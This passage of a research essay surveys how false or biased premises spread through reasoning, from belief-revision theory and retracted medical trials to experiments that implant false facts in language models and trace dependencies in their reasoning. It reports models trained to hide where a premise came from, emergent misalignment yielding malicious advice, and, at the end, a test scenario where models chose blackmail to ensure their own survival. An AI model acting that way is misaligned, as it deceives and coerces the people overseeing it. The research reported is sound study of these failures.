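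The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in 1990 that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes an enormous amount of effort and brings little benefit, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He suggested ranking beliefs instead by how reluctant the reasoner is to give each one up, which he calls epistemic entrenchment, and hoped that this ranking could do most of what a record of reasons does. In his example, you believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then you stop believing that it is raining. The ranking determines whether you also give up the belief about the hat. You give it up if rain was Oscar's only reason to wear the hat, and keep it if he wears the hat in any weather.

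Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared how much work the two approaches take. If the ranking contains all the information in the reasons, it has to change whenever the reasons change, so keeping it up to date should be about as much work as keeping the reasons up to date. A program can record a new inference by writing down its premises, but working out how that inference alters a ranking of everything else is harder. Even when the ranking never changes, the best general bound on the computation needed to use it is exponential in the number of basic beliefs, whereas the bound for Doyle's system without defaults is cubic.

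Doyle also argues that his system can accommodate Harman's conservatism. It only needs a default reason for each belief it adopts, so that it keeps the belief unless somebody has challenged it directly. This works, but it would defeat the purpose of tracing a bias. The official has challenged the carbon price and nobody has challenged the advice about the buses, so the default would keep that advice after its only real support had gone.

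Doyle argues, more usefully, that a system can record reasons without using them all the time. With Michael Wellman, he designed one that consults its records only when this seems worthwhile. The town could do the same on paper. It only needs to know which figures went into the few decisions that would be expensive to get wrong. A documented bias helps the town choose which figures to track, because it identifies a kind of premise that someone may well have to withdraw. It also weakens Gärdenfors's claim that withdrawals are rare, since a single finding about carbon prices can cast doubt on every answer that used one. But researchers may document a bias years after the decision, and the town may not have written down the premise that turned out to matter.

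Harman's observation about people has little bearing on whether a program should keep records because, as Doyle says, people might prefer a system that reasons differently from them if it gives them better results. But the observation does matter for the officials who read a model's advice, since they are likely to remember the conclusion longer than the argument.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

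The classic demonstration is by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), who asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told some students that they had judged 24 of 25 pairs correctly, and others that they had judged only 10 correctly. They then revealed that the scores were fictitious. Students given the high score still rated their own ability higher than those given the low score did. The effect was much weaker when the researchers also explained that people tend to hold on to discredited beliefs.

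In a study by Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), participants read about a risk-taking firefighter and a cautious one. Some read that the risk-taker was successful and the other was not, and others read the reverse. Participants found these cases persuasive, although two cases are poor evidence about firefighters in general. When they learned that both firefighters were invented, their belief in a link between risk-taking and success weakened, but about half of the original effect remained. The remaining belief was stronger among people who had written an explanation of why the link might exist.

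The explanations complicate Harman's reading of such results. Someone who has worked out that risk-takers act faster in an emergency has a new reason for the belief, one that doesn't refer to the invented firefighters. Doyle's system would also keep a belief that had a second reason. But the false cases had led participants to look for reasons on only one side. Those who read the opposite version could just as easily have explained why caution saves lives. A record of premises would show the explanation as independent support, although the person would never have looked for it without the discredited evidence.

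People sometimes keep relying on a false claim even when they remember that it was corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Readers could generally recall the correction, but when they answered questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke, many still relied on the paint and gas. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It occurred even when the correction came immediately after the false message.

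Readers relied on the paint and gas less often if they also received evidence of arson, which gave them another cause for the fire. Readers told only that the closet was empty had no explanation for the smoke except the old one. Similarly, if an official strikes out the carbon price and nobody supplies another figure, people will still have the old $200 in mind.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. After a correction, the misinformation still had a small average effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, which only just reached statistical significance. So corrections removed most of the influence. They worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times, when it came from a credible source, or when time had passed before the correction.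 All three are likely when a town regularly consults a model and researchers document its bias later.

### Retracted trials in medicine

The scientific literature records what rests on what better than any individual does. A paper lists its sources, and databases list the papers that cite it, so the links run in both directions, as in Doyle's system. When a journal retracts a clinical trial, anybody can look up the reviews that used it, but somebody still has to follow the links and redo the calculations.

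*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes VITALITY, a large project that searched for meta-analyses that had included any of 1,330 retracted randomised trials. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials. The retracted trials had some 82,000 citations across two databases, and these led to 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from a retracted trial. Most of the citations were therefore irrelevant to the search, because a paper can mention a trial without basing any of its conclusions on it.

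The team then reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses, removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results. The percentages below allow for the fact that many meta-analyses came from the same review or contained the same trial.

| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
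| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses thus kept both their direction and their statistical significance. All the meta-analyses were exposed to the retracted trials, in the sense used for the town, but most had enough independent support to reach the same basic conclusion without them. The typical meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, about a sixth of its studies. Results based on fewer studies were more likely to change, and the odds of changing direction were 2.6 times as high for a pool of 10 studies as for a pool of 20 or more. In 5 percent of the meta-analyses that the team identified, every trial had been retracted, so nothing was left to recalculate.

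These figures don't measure exactly how many results bad data had distorted. Removing a sound trial would also change some results, because an average of fewer studies is less certain and so can lose its statistical significance. About 29 percent of the trials were also retracted for reasons other than problems with their data.

Other studies found smaller effects. Possamai and colleagues (2025) examined 50 systematic reviews from 25 leading general medical journals. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, removing the retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 out of 173 meta-analyses, or about one in ten. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 50 meta-analyses by Fanelli and colleagues, which found little influence. Fanelli and colleagues suspected, however, that the impact varied with the context. The size of the effect probably depends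 on which reviews a study examines, since the leading journals may publish reviews that include more trials.

Xu and colleagues also looked at the guidelines that doctors use. They identified 68 reviews whose results had changed substantially and found 157 guideline documents that drew on them. A guideline that refers to a distorted review isn't necessarily distorted itself. For example, a 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery had pooled 19 trials and found that patients on droperidol were 36 percent more likely to feel sick than patients on granisetron. Without the retracted trials, only three remained and the difference disappeared. A 2014 guideline referred to this review but didn't use that result.

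The same guideline was more vulnerable to the retractions in what it said about the safety of anti-nausea drugs. It described their safety as well established and cited the valid meta-analyses that summarised the evidence. The review had used eight trials to compare droperidol with a placebo for dizziness, a side effect, none of which remained after the retractions. The citation alone doesn't show how much the guideline's judgment depended on that comparison, since a large amount of other data also supported it. Somebody would have to read the guideline and work out which results it used.

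Reviewers can hardly be blamed for including a trial that was retracted after their review was published. In the sample by Possamai and colleagues, 74 percent of the reviews came out before the retraction, according to CRESS, the French research centre behind the study. But in the VITALITY sample, 38 percent of the reviews appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Those reviewers apparently missed a retraction they could have found by checking.

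Retraction notices may not slow the spread of a discredited result. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint on 172 clinical trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached some other notice to 41. The remaining 70 had no notice. Citations of the flagged and unflagged papers rose and fell in much the same way, peaking about four to five years after publication, and the researchers found little evidence that any kind of notice affected citations.

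Timing may explain much of this. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when the trials were already established in the literature and in databases. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that results for one author's papers apply generally. The researchers reply that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Reviewers can at least find a formal notice, but BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* points out that retracted studies are only a small part of the flawed evidence in medicine.

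## How far biased premises spread in language models

No record lists which of a language model's conclusions depend on a given premise, the way citations show which reviews used a retracted trial. To find out how far a false premise spreads, researchers deliberately put one into a model, called an implanted fact. They then ask this model and a copy without the implanted fact about something several steps removed from it, and compare the answers.

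In these experiments, a false fact often affected answers to questions that didn't mention it. The evidence about values is more limited. A political lean that was clear on a questionnaire did not predict how models voted on real laws, and none of the studies below tests whether such a lean affects estimates about distant subjects.

### A wrong temperature for baking cakes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One of them was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. The researchers compared three methods:

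- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions asserting the false fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Direct editing.** An algorithm changed selected connections inside the model so that it would complete a sentence about baking with "450" instead of "350".
- **Training on synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

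The researchers then gave each version three kinds of test: practical tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven; questions about direct consequences, such as the heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs; and rough calculations (Fermi estimates), such as what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Operating temperature affects how long an oven lasts, so a model that treats 450 degrees as correct should give a higher estimate of repair spending. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers excluded unclear answers.

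Prompting and document training both spread the false facts to all three kinds of question. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing mostly failed. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and the model didn't use the fact in other tasks.

The two successful methods, prompting and training on invented documents, produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while most models trained on documents kept it and defended it with details from those documents. Document training therefore made the false fact hardest to dislodge, although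 prompting affected answers to about as many kinds of question.

More reasoning didn't help either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on some of the same facts and had it think for longer before answering. In one case it recalled that 350 degrees is common advice but still settled on 450. Models changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. A town official who asks a model to double-check its carbon price may therefore get the same price with more arguments for it.

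Giving the model a document worked better. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the false facts fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account shifted the original, untrained model toward that account by a similar amount, so the models seem to have followed whatever document they had just been given.

Some of the 24 facts were brittle. They ranged from plausible news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, through technical errors about Roman concrete, to claims that contradict basic science, for which document training was least reliable. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as the mistake when researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to the false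 answer accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how well training implanted a fact. An inflated carbon price is much closer to the plausible facts than to a new law of gravity, so we should expect it to be hard to correct.

The variety of the documents mattered too. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description repeated the fact just as readily when asked directly, but used it much less on the more distant questions. Ordinary training texts express an attitude in many settings, which may help it spread.

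### What the estimates leave unmeasured

An answer can use a false fact without being much different as a result. Another of the implanted facts was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios taken from the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. These are the three answers they print:

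| Version of the model | Did it use the false fact? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents | Yes, as a reason for demand | $66 million |
| Prompted | Yes, as a reason for demand | $23 million |
| Directly edited | No | $23.4 million |

The prompted model's estimate was exposed to the false fact, yet it is almost the same as the estimate from the model that ignored the fact. The highest figure includes $12.7 million from research partnerships, which nobody had asked about. We can't measure an effect from one answer per model, since another attempt might have given quite different numbers. But the example is a reason for caution about the main results, which count how many answers agree with the false fact. That count shows that exposure is common, but it doesn't measure how far the estimates moved, so we can't tell from it how much contamination follows.

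### False facts in the prompt

Document training needs a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that believes any fact placed between two markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, with each fact placed before the documents about it. They then gave the model facts it had never seen.

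An answer counts as belief only if it relies on the fact and never mentions that the prompt supplied it. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model relied on most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about that specific fact. The exception was facts about events after the model's training data ended. The model also gave in more easily when a user pushed back.

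The original model's reasoning showed more clearly where a false fact came from. In a separate comparison on 80 false facts, the model went along with the fact in 30 percent of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8 percent. After training, the model's reasoning presents such claims as memories. Given the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it wrote that it remembered this, then calculated the company's age as 28. A reader of that reasoning would find the false premise but would be wrong about its source.

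The result may not hold for larger models. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B went along with about 90 percent of the facts, but did so without citing the prompt no more than 20 percent of the time. Sutradhar and Roger trained the smaller model further, rewarding it for using the fact and never mentioning the source. Its scores went up, but they note that this may have taught the model not to mention the prompt without changing what it believes.

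They therefore also examined the model's internal activity with a technique that converts it into words. When the original model read a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in this readout. In the trained model, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is some evidence that the model had stopped treating the fact as false, although Slocum and colleagues had found that they could still distinguish most implanted facts from genuine ones with a more demanding internal test.

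Many of the estimates in this study are only a few inferences away from the false fact. One question is how high above sea level Canada's capital is, after a prompt that puts the capital in the Himalayas. Another requires subtracting the year Facebook began from the year in which, according to the prompt, Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python. The bakery's repair budget takes more inferences to reach, but neither study sorts its questions by the number of inferences. It is therefore unclear whether a false premise has less influence on conclusions that are more inferences away, or how quickly its influence fades if so.

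### Wrong equations from users

People also give models false premises by accident. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, took 400 mathematics problems and added plausible but wrong equations like those a student might include when asking for help. They counted only problems that a model had solved without the added equations, so the model had the knowledge to reject the errors.

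The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eight models. The first column is below 100 because a model that solves a problem once doesn't always solve it again.

| Model | Without wrong equations | With wrong equations | With wrong equations and an instruction to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 95.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
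| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

All five models lost accuracy, and telling them to correct errors made two of them worse. With that instruction, the models properly corrected the equations in 48 percent of cases, up from about 10 percent without it. In another 35 percent they tried but missed an error or introduced a new one, and in the remaining 17 percent they didn't try.

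Feng and colleagues inserted a correct equation at different points in the reasoning of three small Llama models, and found that it helped most when it came early. At the first step, it raised the accuracy of the 3B model from 38 to about 71 percent, compared with 88 percent on problems without wrong equations. Corrections after the first tenth of the reasoning helped less, and in the 1B model they could be worse than no correction. This is probably because steps before the correction had already used the wrong equation, and correcting the equation doesn't revise them.

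The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrects the user's error. Together with the instruction, this training raised its accuracy on the problems with wrong equations to 95.7 percent. The retrained model scored almost exactly the same on clean problems, slightly below the original model's 98 percent. Only 80 percent of its corrections were fully right, so it reached many correct answers despite a faulty correction.

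These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at mathematics, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model would do now. Qwen3-8B, which Sutradhar and Roger used, came out in 2025 and still went along with false facts from its prompt in 30 percent of answers before any special training. But stating that Bill Gates founded Apple is a different test from inserting a bad equation into a problem, and Qwen3-8B is a small model, so a large one might behave differently.

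Correcting a user's equation should also be easier for a model than checking its own carbon price, because the model can compare the equation with facts it has already learned.

### A questionnaire and 48 referenda

Researchers who implant a fact in a model know what the premise is, but those who start from a documented bias have to assume that the model also uses the judgment measured in a survey when it does its work. Barmettler gives a reason to doubt this, since the models leaned left on the Swiss questionnaire but sided mostly with the centre parties on the referenda.

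Two findings point in this direction. The weaker is the correlation of −0.25 between a model's position on the questionnaire and the political direction of its votes. The p-value was 0.55, so a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up more than half the time if there were no relationship. But with only eight models, the data are compatible, by the usual approximation, with any true correlation from about −0.8 to 0.55, which includes a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

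That correlation is also hard to interpret because the 66 models differed so little on the main left–right dimension of the questionnaire. In four of the six parties, the politicians varied more than the models did. A correlation across models can only detect the effect of differences between them. If every model leaned left by the same amount, and the lean affected every vote, the correlation would still be zero.

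Barmettler also measured the lean that the models share. He ordered the six parties from left to right and calculated, for each of the eight models, how agreement with a party correlated with its position. On the questionnaire, agreement fell towards the right, with an average correlation of −0.77. On the referenda, the average was +0.34, and the correlation was higher for all eight models. This is much better evidence that the lean on the questionnaire did not carry over to the referenda.

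It still has several possible explanations:

- **Caution.** Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Left-wing parties tend to favour change, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing whatever its values are. The other six models didn't show this pattern to a significant degree.
- **The answer format.** The questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda only two. Barmettler argues that this could lower agreement overall but not reverse its direction.
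- **Memory.** GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals, and it may have read the results in training. Barmettler argues that remembering results would not explain the shift. But a model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that usually win, which could well be those of the centre. Votes held after a model's release, which it can't have memorised, showed no significant drop in agreement with the public, but there were few of them.
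- **Language.** The main comparison used German. Mistral approved 17 percent of the proposals in German and 38 percent in Italian, so its votes are partly a product of the wording.

A documented bias can still be a reason to expect error in the domain where it was found, but Barmettler's results are a good reason to define that domain narrowly. A model's lean on a questionnaire is evidence about how it answers short policy questions, and much weaker evidence about how it judges a particular bill. The German survey also supports a narrow definition, since models with green attitudes did not put a high price on carbon.

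A town that has read only that models are green or left-wing therefore has little reason to suspect a particular figure in its budget. It would learn more by measuring the premise as the model uses it. For example, it could ask the model for several bus calculations and compare the carbon price used in each with a published figure.

The referendum results are also compatible with a lean that reaches the votes but seldom decides them. A bill's costs, legal details and side effects may outweigh a small push to the left. In that case, the votes were exposed to the lean, but most were not contaminated by it. The results don't distinguish this from a lean that never reached the votes, because nobody examined which premises each vote was based on.

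### Other tasks that a bias might affect

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4) to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times for each country. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 percent in Spain and 14 percent in Germany, compared with 40 to 45 percent in typical European budgets. They gave housing between 8 and 9 percent, about four times its usual share.

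Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models favour what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, over long-standing government spending commitments. The pattern doesn't look like an ordinary political lean, since left-wing models would be expected to favour redistribution and not to set pensions so low. The models didn't divide by country either, as Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek gave the most similar budgets.

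Some of the numbers could also come from models starting with equal shares and adjusting them too little. Twelve equal shares would be 8.3 percent each, which is close to the models' average for housing in both countries and to GPT-4o's 8 percent for pensions. A model that budgeted this way would overfund small areas and underfund large ones even if it had no bias toward housing. The list of areas also includes education, which the reference shares leave out, so the comparison itself accounts for some of the shortfall in pensions. And the instructions for both countries mentioned a housing shortage or crisis. Even if the pattern is a bias, the study measured only the budgets, so it can't show which judgment produced them.

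Results on classification tasks are also mixed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* assigned political roles to models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had them detect hate speech. The roles had modest effects compared with those of model size and the group that the speech targeted. When the models judged the sentiment of texts on various topics, they did best with a centrist role or none. However, a role assigned in a prompt is a crude substitute for a lean acquired in training, because the prompt states the role explicitly. The paper also cites work by Shangbin Feng and colleagues that traced political bias from training texts into detectors of hate speech and misinformation, so a lean can carry over from training into at least some tasks.

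In *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Nian and colleagues (2025) looked at biased steps inside the reasoning itself. One test question describes a Muslim and a Mormon who both fled a place shortly before a bomb exploded there, and asks who probably planted it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A small DeepSeek model's reasoning was heading towards that answer, but then introduced a stereotype about Muslims and terrorism, and the model answered that it was the Muslim.

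Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reasoning step for stereotyping. They deleted every step that contained stereotyping and gave the remaining reasoning to two other models, whose accuracy rose in all four comparisons. This is the most direct evidence here that an ordinary social bias can work as a premise. However, the test used only questions the DeepSeek models had got wrong, so cutting other parts of the reasoning might also have helped. The stereotype is also only one step from the accusation, so the result provides little evidence about more distant conclusions.

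### Spread through a premise or a general change

A bias can appear to spread through premises when training has in fact changed the model more generally. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user could then give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, such as marriage, which could not be inferred from the insecure code. The shifts from economics to food in the models of Graham and colleagues may be a milder case.

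The implanted-fact experiments have similar side effects. Slocum and colleagues found that a simpler version of document training made models bring up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. One model had learned that a drug for the nerve disease ALS did very well in trials. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it worked the drug into the story. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and changing how the model learned from the documents reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Some of the mentions in distant answers could therefore occur because the model repeats the fact too readily, as may have happened in the tuition estimates.

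Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as orrenite, a made-up substance. Their model, which learned to accept facts only from a marked place in its prompt, kept most of this ability.

Bias should spread in a more orderly way when it works through a premise. The premise that cakes need 450 degrees should raise a model's estimate of a bakery's repair bill and leave its estimate of a shoe shop's rent unchanged. The conclusion should also change by as much as the premise implies. In the town's calculation, using a carbon price of $80 instead of $200 should reverse the advice to buy the buses. If the model recommends the buses at either price, its advice must rest on something else, and correcting the carbon price won't fix it.

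Both kinds of spread can occur in the same model. The answers about bakeries fit a false oven temperature that the questions never mention, which is hard to explain unless the model made some inference from it. But a study that reports a shift on distant questions without testing unrelated ones for comparison can't distinguish the two kinds.

### From a false fact to a value lean

An implanted fact is in some ways a poor stand-in for a value lean that a model picked up in ordinary training. Researchers can state the fact in a sentence and know that it is false, but a lean has no agreed wording, and people may dispute whether it is an error. The model also learns the fact from tens of thousands of documents that all support it, whereas ordinary training texts come from many people who disagree about the climate or future generations.

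How the premise enters a calculation also matters. An oven temperature is already a number that a model can use. The view that future people matter a great deal must first be converted into a discount rate or a carbon price, and the bias could be lost in the conversion. But a real bias may influence several figures in the same calculation, while a false oven temperature affects only what depends on heat.

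The questions in these experiments are also unusual, because researchers wrote them so that the false fact would make a difference. We should not expect it to affect the same share of answers in ordinary use, where most questions have nothing to do with cakes. A judgment about how much the future matters is probably relevant to many more questions, though its effect on each could be small.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test beliefs about values. Barmettler tested whether a lean carries over to votes, the budget study measured allocations but not the values behind them, and Wu and colleagues followed stereotypes for a single step. None of these studies follows a value lean from ordinary training into estimates several inferences away. The claim that a model's values distort its distant conclusions is therefore an extrapolation from findings about false facts, which do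 spread this way.

Researchers could test whether a bias spreads through a premise by combining existing methods. They could repeat the survey experiment of Liu and colleagues, varying the share of answers that give future people extra weight. They would then ask each version of the model how high a town should build its sea wall or how often it should replace its water pipes, along with some questions where the future doesn't matter. If the recommended wall got higher as the weight on future people rose, and the unrelated answers did not change, the bias would have spread through a premise, and the differences in height would measure by how much.

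## Tracing dependencies in a model's written reasoning

A town official who wants to know which parts of a model's answer depend on the carbon price has only the answer and whatever reasoning the model wrote down, unlike researchers who implant a fact. The official could read the reasoning and note where the price is used, or could change the price, run the model again and see what else changes. Researchers have automated both methods. Reading takes less work, but it shows only how the written steps connect. Changing the premise tests whether it affects the answer, which is closer to what the official wants to know, although the best evidence that this method works comes from artificial logic puzzles.

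### Asking a model for the premises of each step

Besides defining premises formally, Mukherjee and colleagues built a procedure for finding them in solutions to maths problems. It has three stages:

1. **Extract.** For each step, a model reads the problem and the solution so far, and names the earlier steps that this one uses. The answers form a graph, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it.
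2. **Check.** The model checks the calculation in each step on its own. It then checks whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. **Propagate.** A program follows the arrows. If a step passed both checks but at least one of its premises is wrong, the program marks the step as an accumulation error.

Suppose an official has marked the carbon price of $200 as wrong. The multiplication in the step "40,000 tonnes at $200 is worth $8 million" is correct, so the step passes the checks, but the program marks it as an accumulation error because it uses that price. The mark then spreads to everything that depends on that value. As in Doyle's system, the mark shows that a conclusion depends on the $200 price, but not whether the price changed the conclusion.

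To test the procedure, the researchers had a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, label the premises and errors in solutions to four sets of problems. They checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 69 percent of the premises GPT-4o named were among the labeled premises (precision), and it found 90 percent of the labeled premises (recall). On easier school problems, precision was 86 percent and recall was 94 percent.

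Recall matters more than precision for tracing a bias, because a missed premise can make a conclusion that depends on the bias look independent of it, while an extra premise only causes an unnecessary check. But at 69 percent precision, nearly a third of the links are spurious, and one spurious link can wrongly flag every step that follows from it as depending on the bias.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about one pair of steps at a time, such as whether step 3 is a premise of step 8. On correct solutions to the school problems, this raised GPT-4o's recall from 94 to 99 percent but lowered its precision from 89 to 75 percent. On solutions with inserted errors, both fell. The model often counted indirect premises as direct ones, as if the carbon price were an immediate premise of the library advice. That mistake is fairly harmless here, since the library advice does rest on the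 price. The greater drawback is the number of questions. A 20-step solution has 190 pairs to ask about, while asking for all of a step's premises at once takes at most 20 questions.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a prompt that requests all direct links at once, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, and excludes any below 0.3. These scores would be useful for policy advice, where the text often only implies a link, because an official could check the links with the lowest confidence first.

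Models were 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at finding errors when they checked each step against only its premises than when they saw the whole solution so far. The improvement was largest for accumulation errors. In incorrect solutions to the school problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12 percent of these errors when it saw the whole solution so far and 58 percent when it saw only the premises. GPT-4o's rate rose from 13 to 45 percent.

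The narrower view also led the models to reject more correct steps. Llama's accuracy on those steps fell from 97 to 89 percent, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate overall on MATH. Errors that researchers had planted were easier to find than the solver's own errors, so tests with planted errors probably overstate how well the method would work on a real bias. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

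### Premise trees and logic solvers

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool built on this kind of graph. It extracts premises in the same way, checks factual claims by web search, and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from its premises. Red lines show where errors spread, so a user can click on the final answer and trace an error back to its source.

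The researchers tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 long pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a plain prompt found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were right. About 44 percent of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from propagation, where the tool wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. An official who wrongly marked a premise as biased would likewise go on to flag the conclusions that depended on it.

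Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, although the study did not measure how well they would have done without it. One of them used it on a baseball question and noticed that the model had first marked some statistics as uncertain. Later steps used them as established fact, with no new evidence. A model could likewise guess a carbon price and later treat it as fact, and a premise tree would help an official find the original guess.

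*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks steps while the reasoning model is still writing. The reasoning model splits each step into the context it uses, the background assumptions it would normally leave unstated, and a conclusion. Another model translates these into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the context and assumptions could be true while the conclusion is false. If the step scores too low, the reasoning model rewrites it.

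This improved 133 of 168 results across seven models and eight sets of problems. On questions about American tax law, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60 to 73 percent, and the share of steps that failed verification fell from 33 to 11 percent. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5's accuracy barely changed, and its share of unverified steps rose from 55 to 68 percent.

A solver would not catch the carbon bias, because the value of the avoided emissions follows from a price of $200. In LogicTrack, a model also judges whether the background assumptions are acceptable, but it might accept the price if it had the same bias. The method could still help the town by getting the model to write the assumption down, so somebody can question it.

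### Replacing a premise and running the model again

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tests whether a reasoning step depends on a premise by changing the premise. The test uses puzzles about invented categories, such as "Bunpuses are belnuses" and "Rex is a bunpus", which together imply that Rex is a belnus. Each puzzle comes with a correct proof, so the true dependencies are known. Nakamura replaces the key term in one premise with a new symbol, runs the model again, and compares each step's conclusion with the original. If the conclusion changes, the step probably depends on the premise. As a control, Nakamura also rewords the premise without changing its meaning, because a step whose conclusion changes after rewording is sensitive to the wording.

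On 50 puzzles with GPT-4o, the test had a precision of 79 percent and a recall of 82 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.81. The baseline, which runs the same question five times and checks whether the steps agree, scored 0.34. It was bound to do badly because a step that stays the same across five runs could depend on any of the premises. A simple text comparison scored 0.79, so the careful comparison of conclusions added little.

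Nakamura also reports that 66 percent of the correct solutions contained at least one step that did not react to a premise it needed. This figure results from a blind spot in the test, so it does not show that GPT-4o often got the right answer by the wrong reasoning. Every such case involved a premise that introduces an individual, like "Rex is a bunpus". The test renames "bunpus" wherever it occurs, so the premises become "Zqbunpuses are belnuses" and "Rex is a zqbunpus". It still follows that Rex is a belnus, so the conclusion should stay the same even though it depends on the premise. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the blind spot affected 49 of the 50 puzzles.

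Renaming the term in only one premise breaks the chain and reveals many of these dependencies, but it also changes later steps. Nakamura therefore ignored a change in a step if the step just before it had also changed. Combining the two kinds of renaming with this filter gave an F1 of 0.82.

Changing the carbon price from $200 to $80 is like renaming a term in one premise, since the other inputs can stay the same. An official would run into the blind spot by halving the price and doubling the tonnage together, which leaves the value of the avoided carbon unchanged. The official should also run each version more than once, because 36 of the test's 39 false alarms came from GPT-4o varying its output between runs, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness.

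### Changing steps in less formal reasoning

Longer, less formal reasoning is harder to test because it repeats itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step usually had no meaningful effect, since the model could recover the answer from other steps.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, test a sentence's influence by deleting it, letting the model continue from that point many times, and deleting the idea again whenever it returns. In a test scenario where models resort to blackmail, the models often wrote that they had to ensure their own survival. These sentences were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. A reader who extracted premises from the text could easily have overestimated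 how much self-preservation affected the decision.

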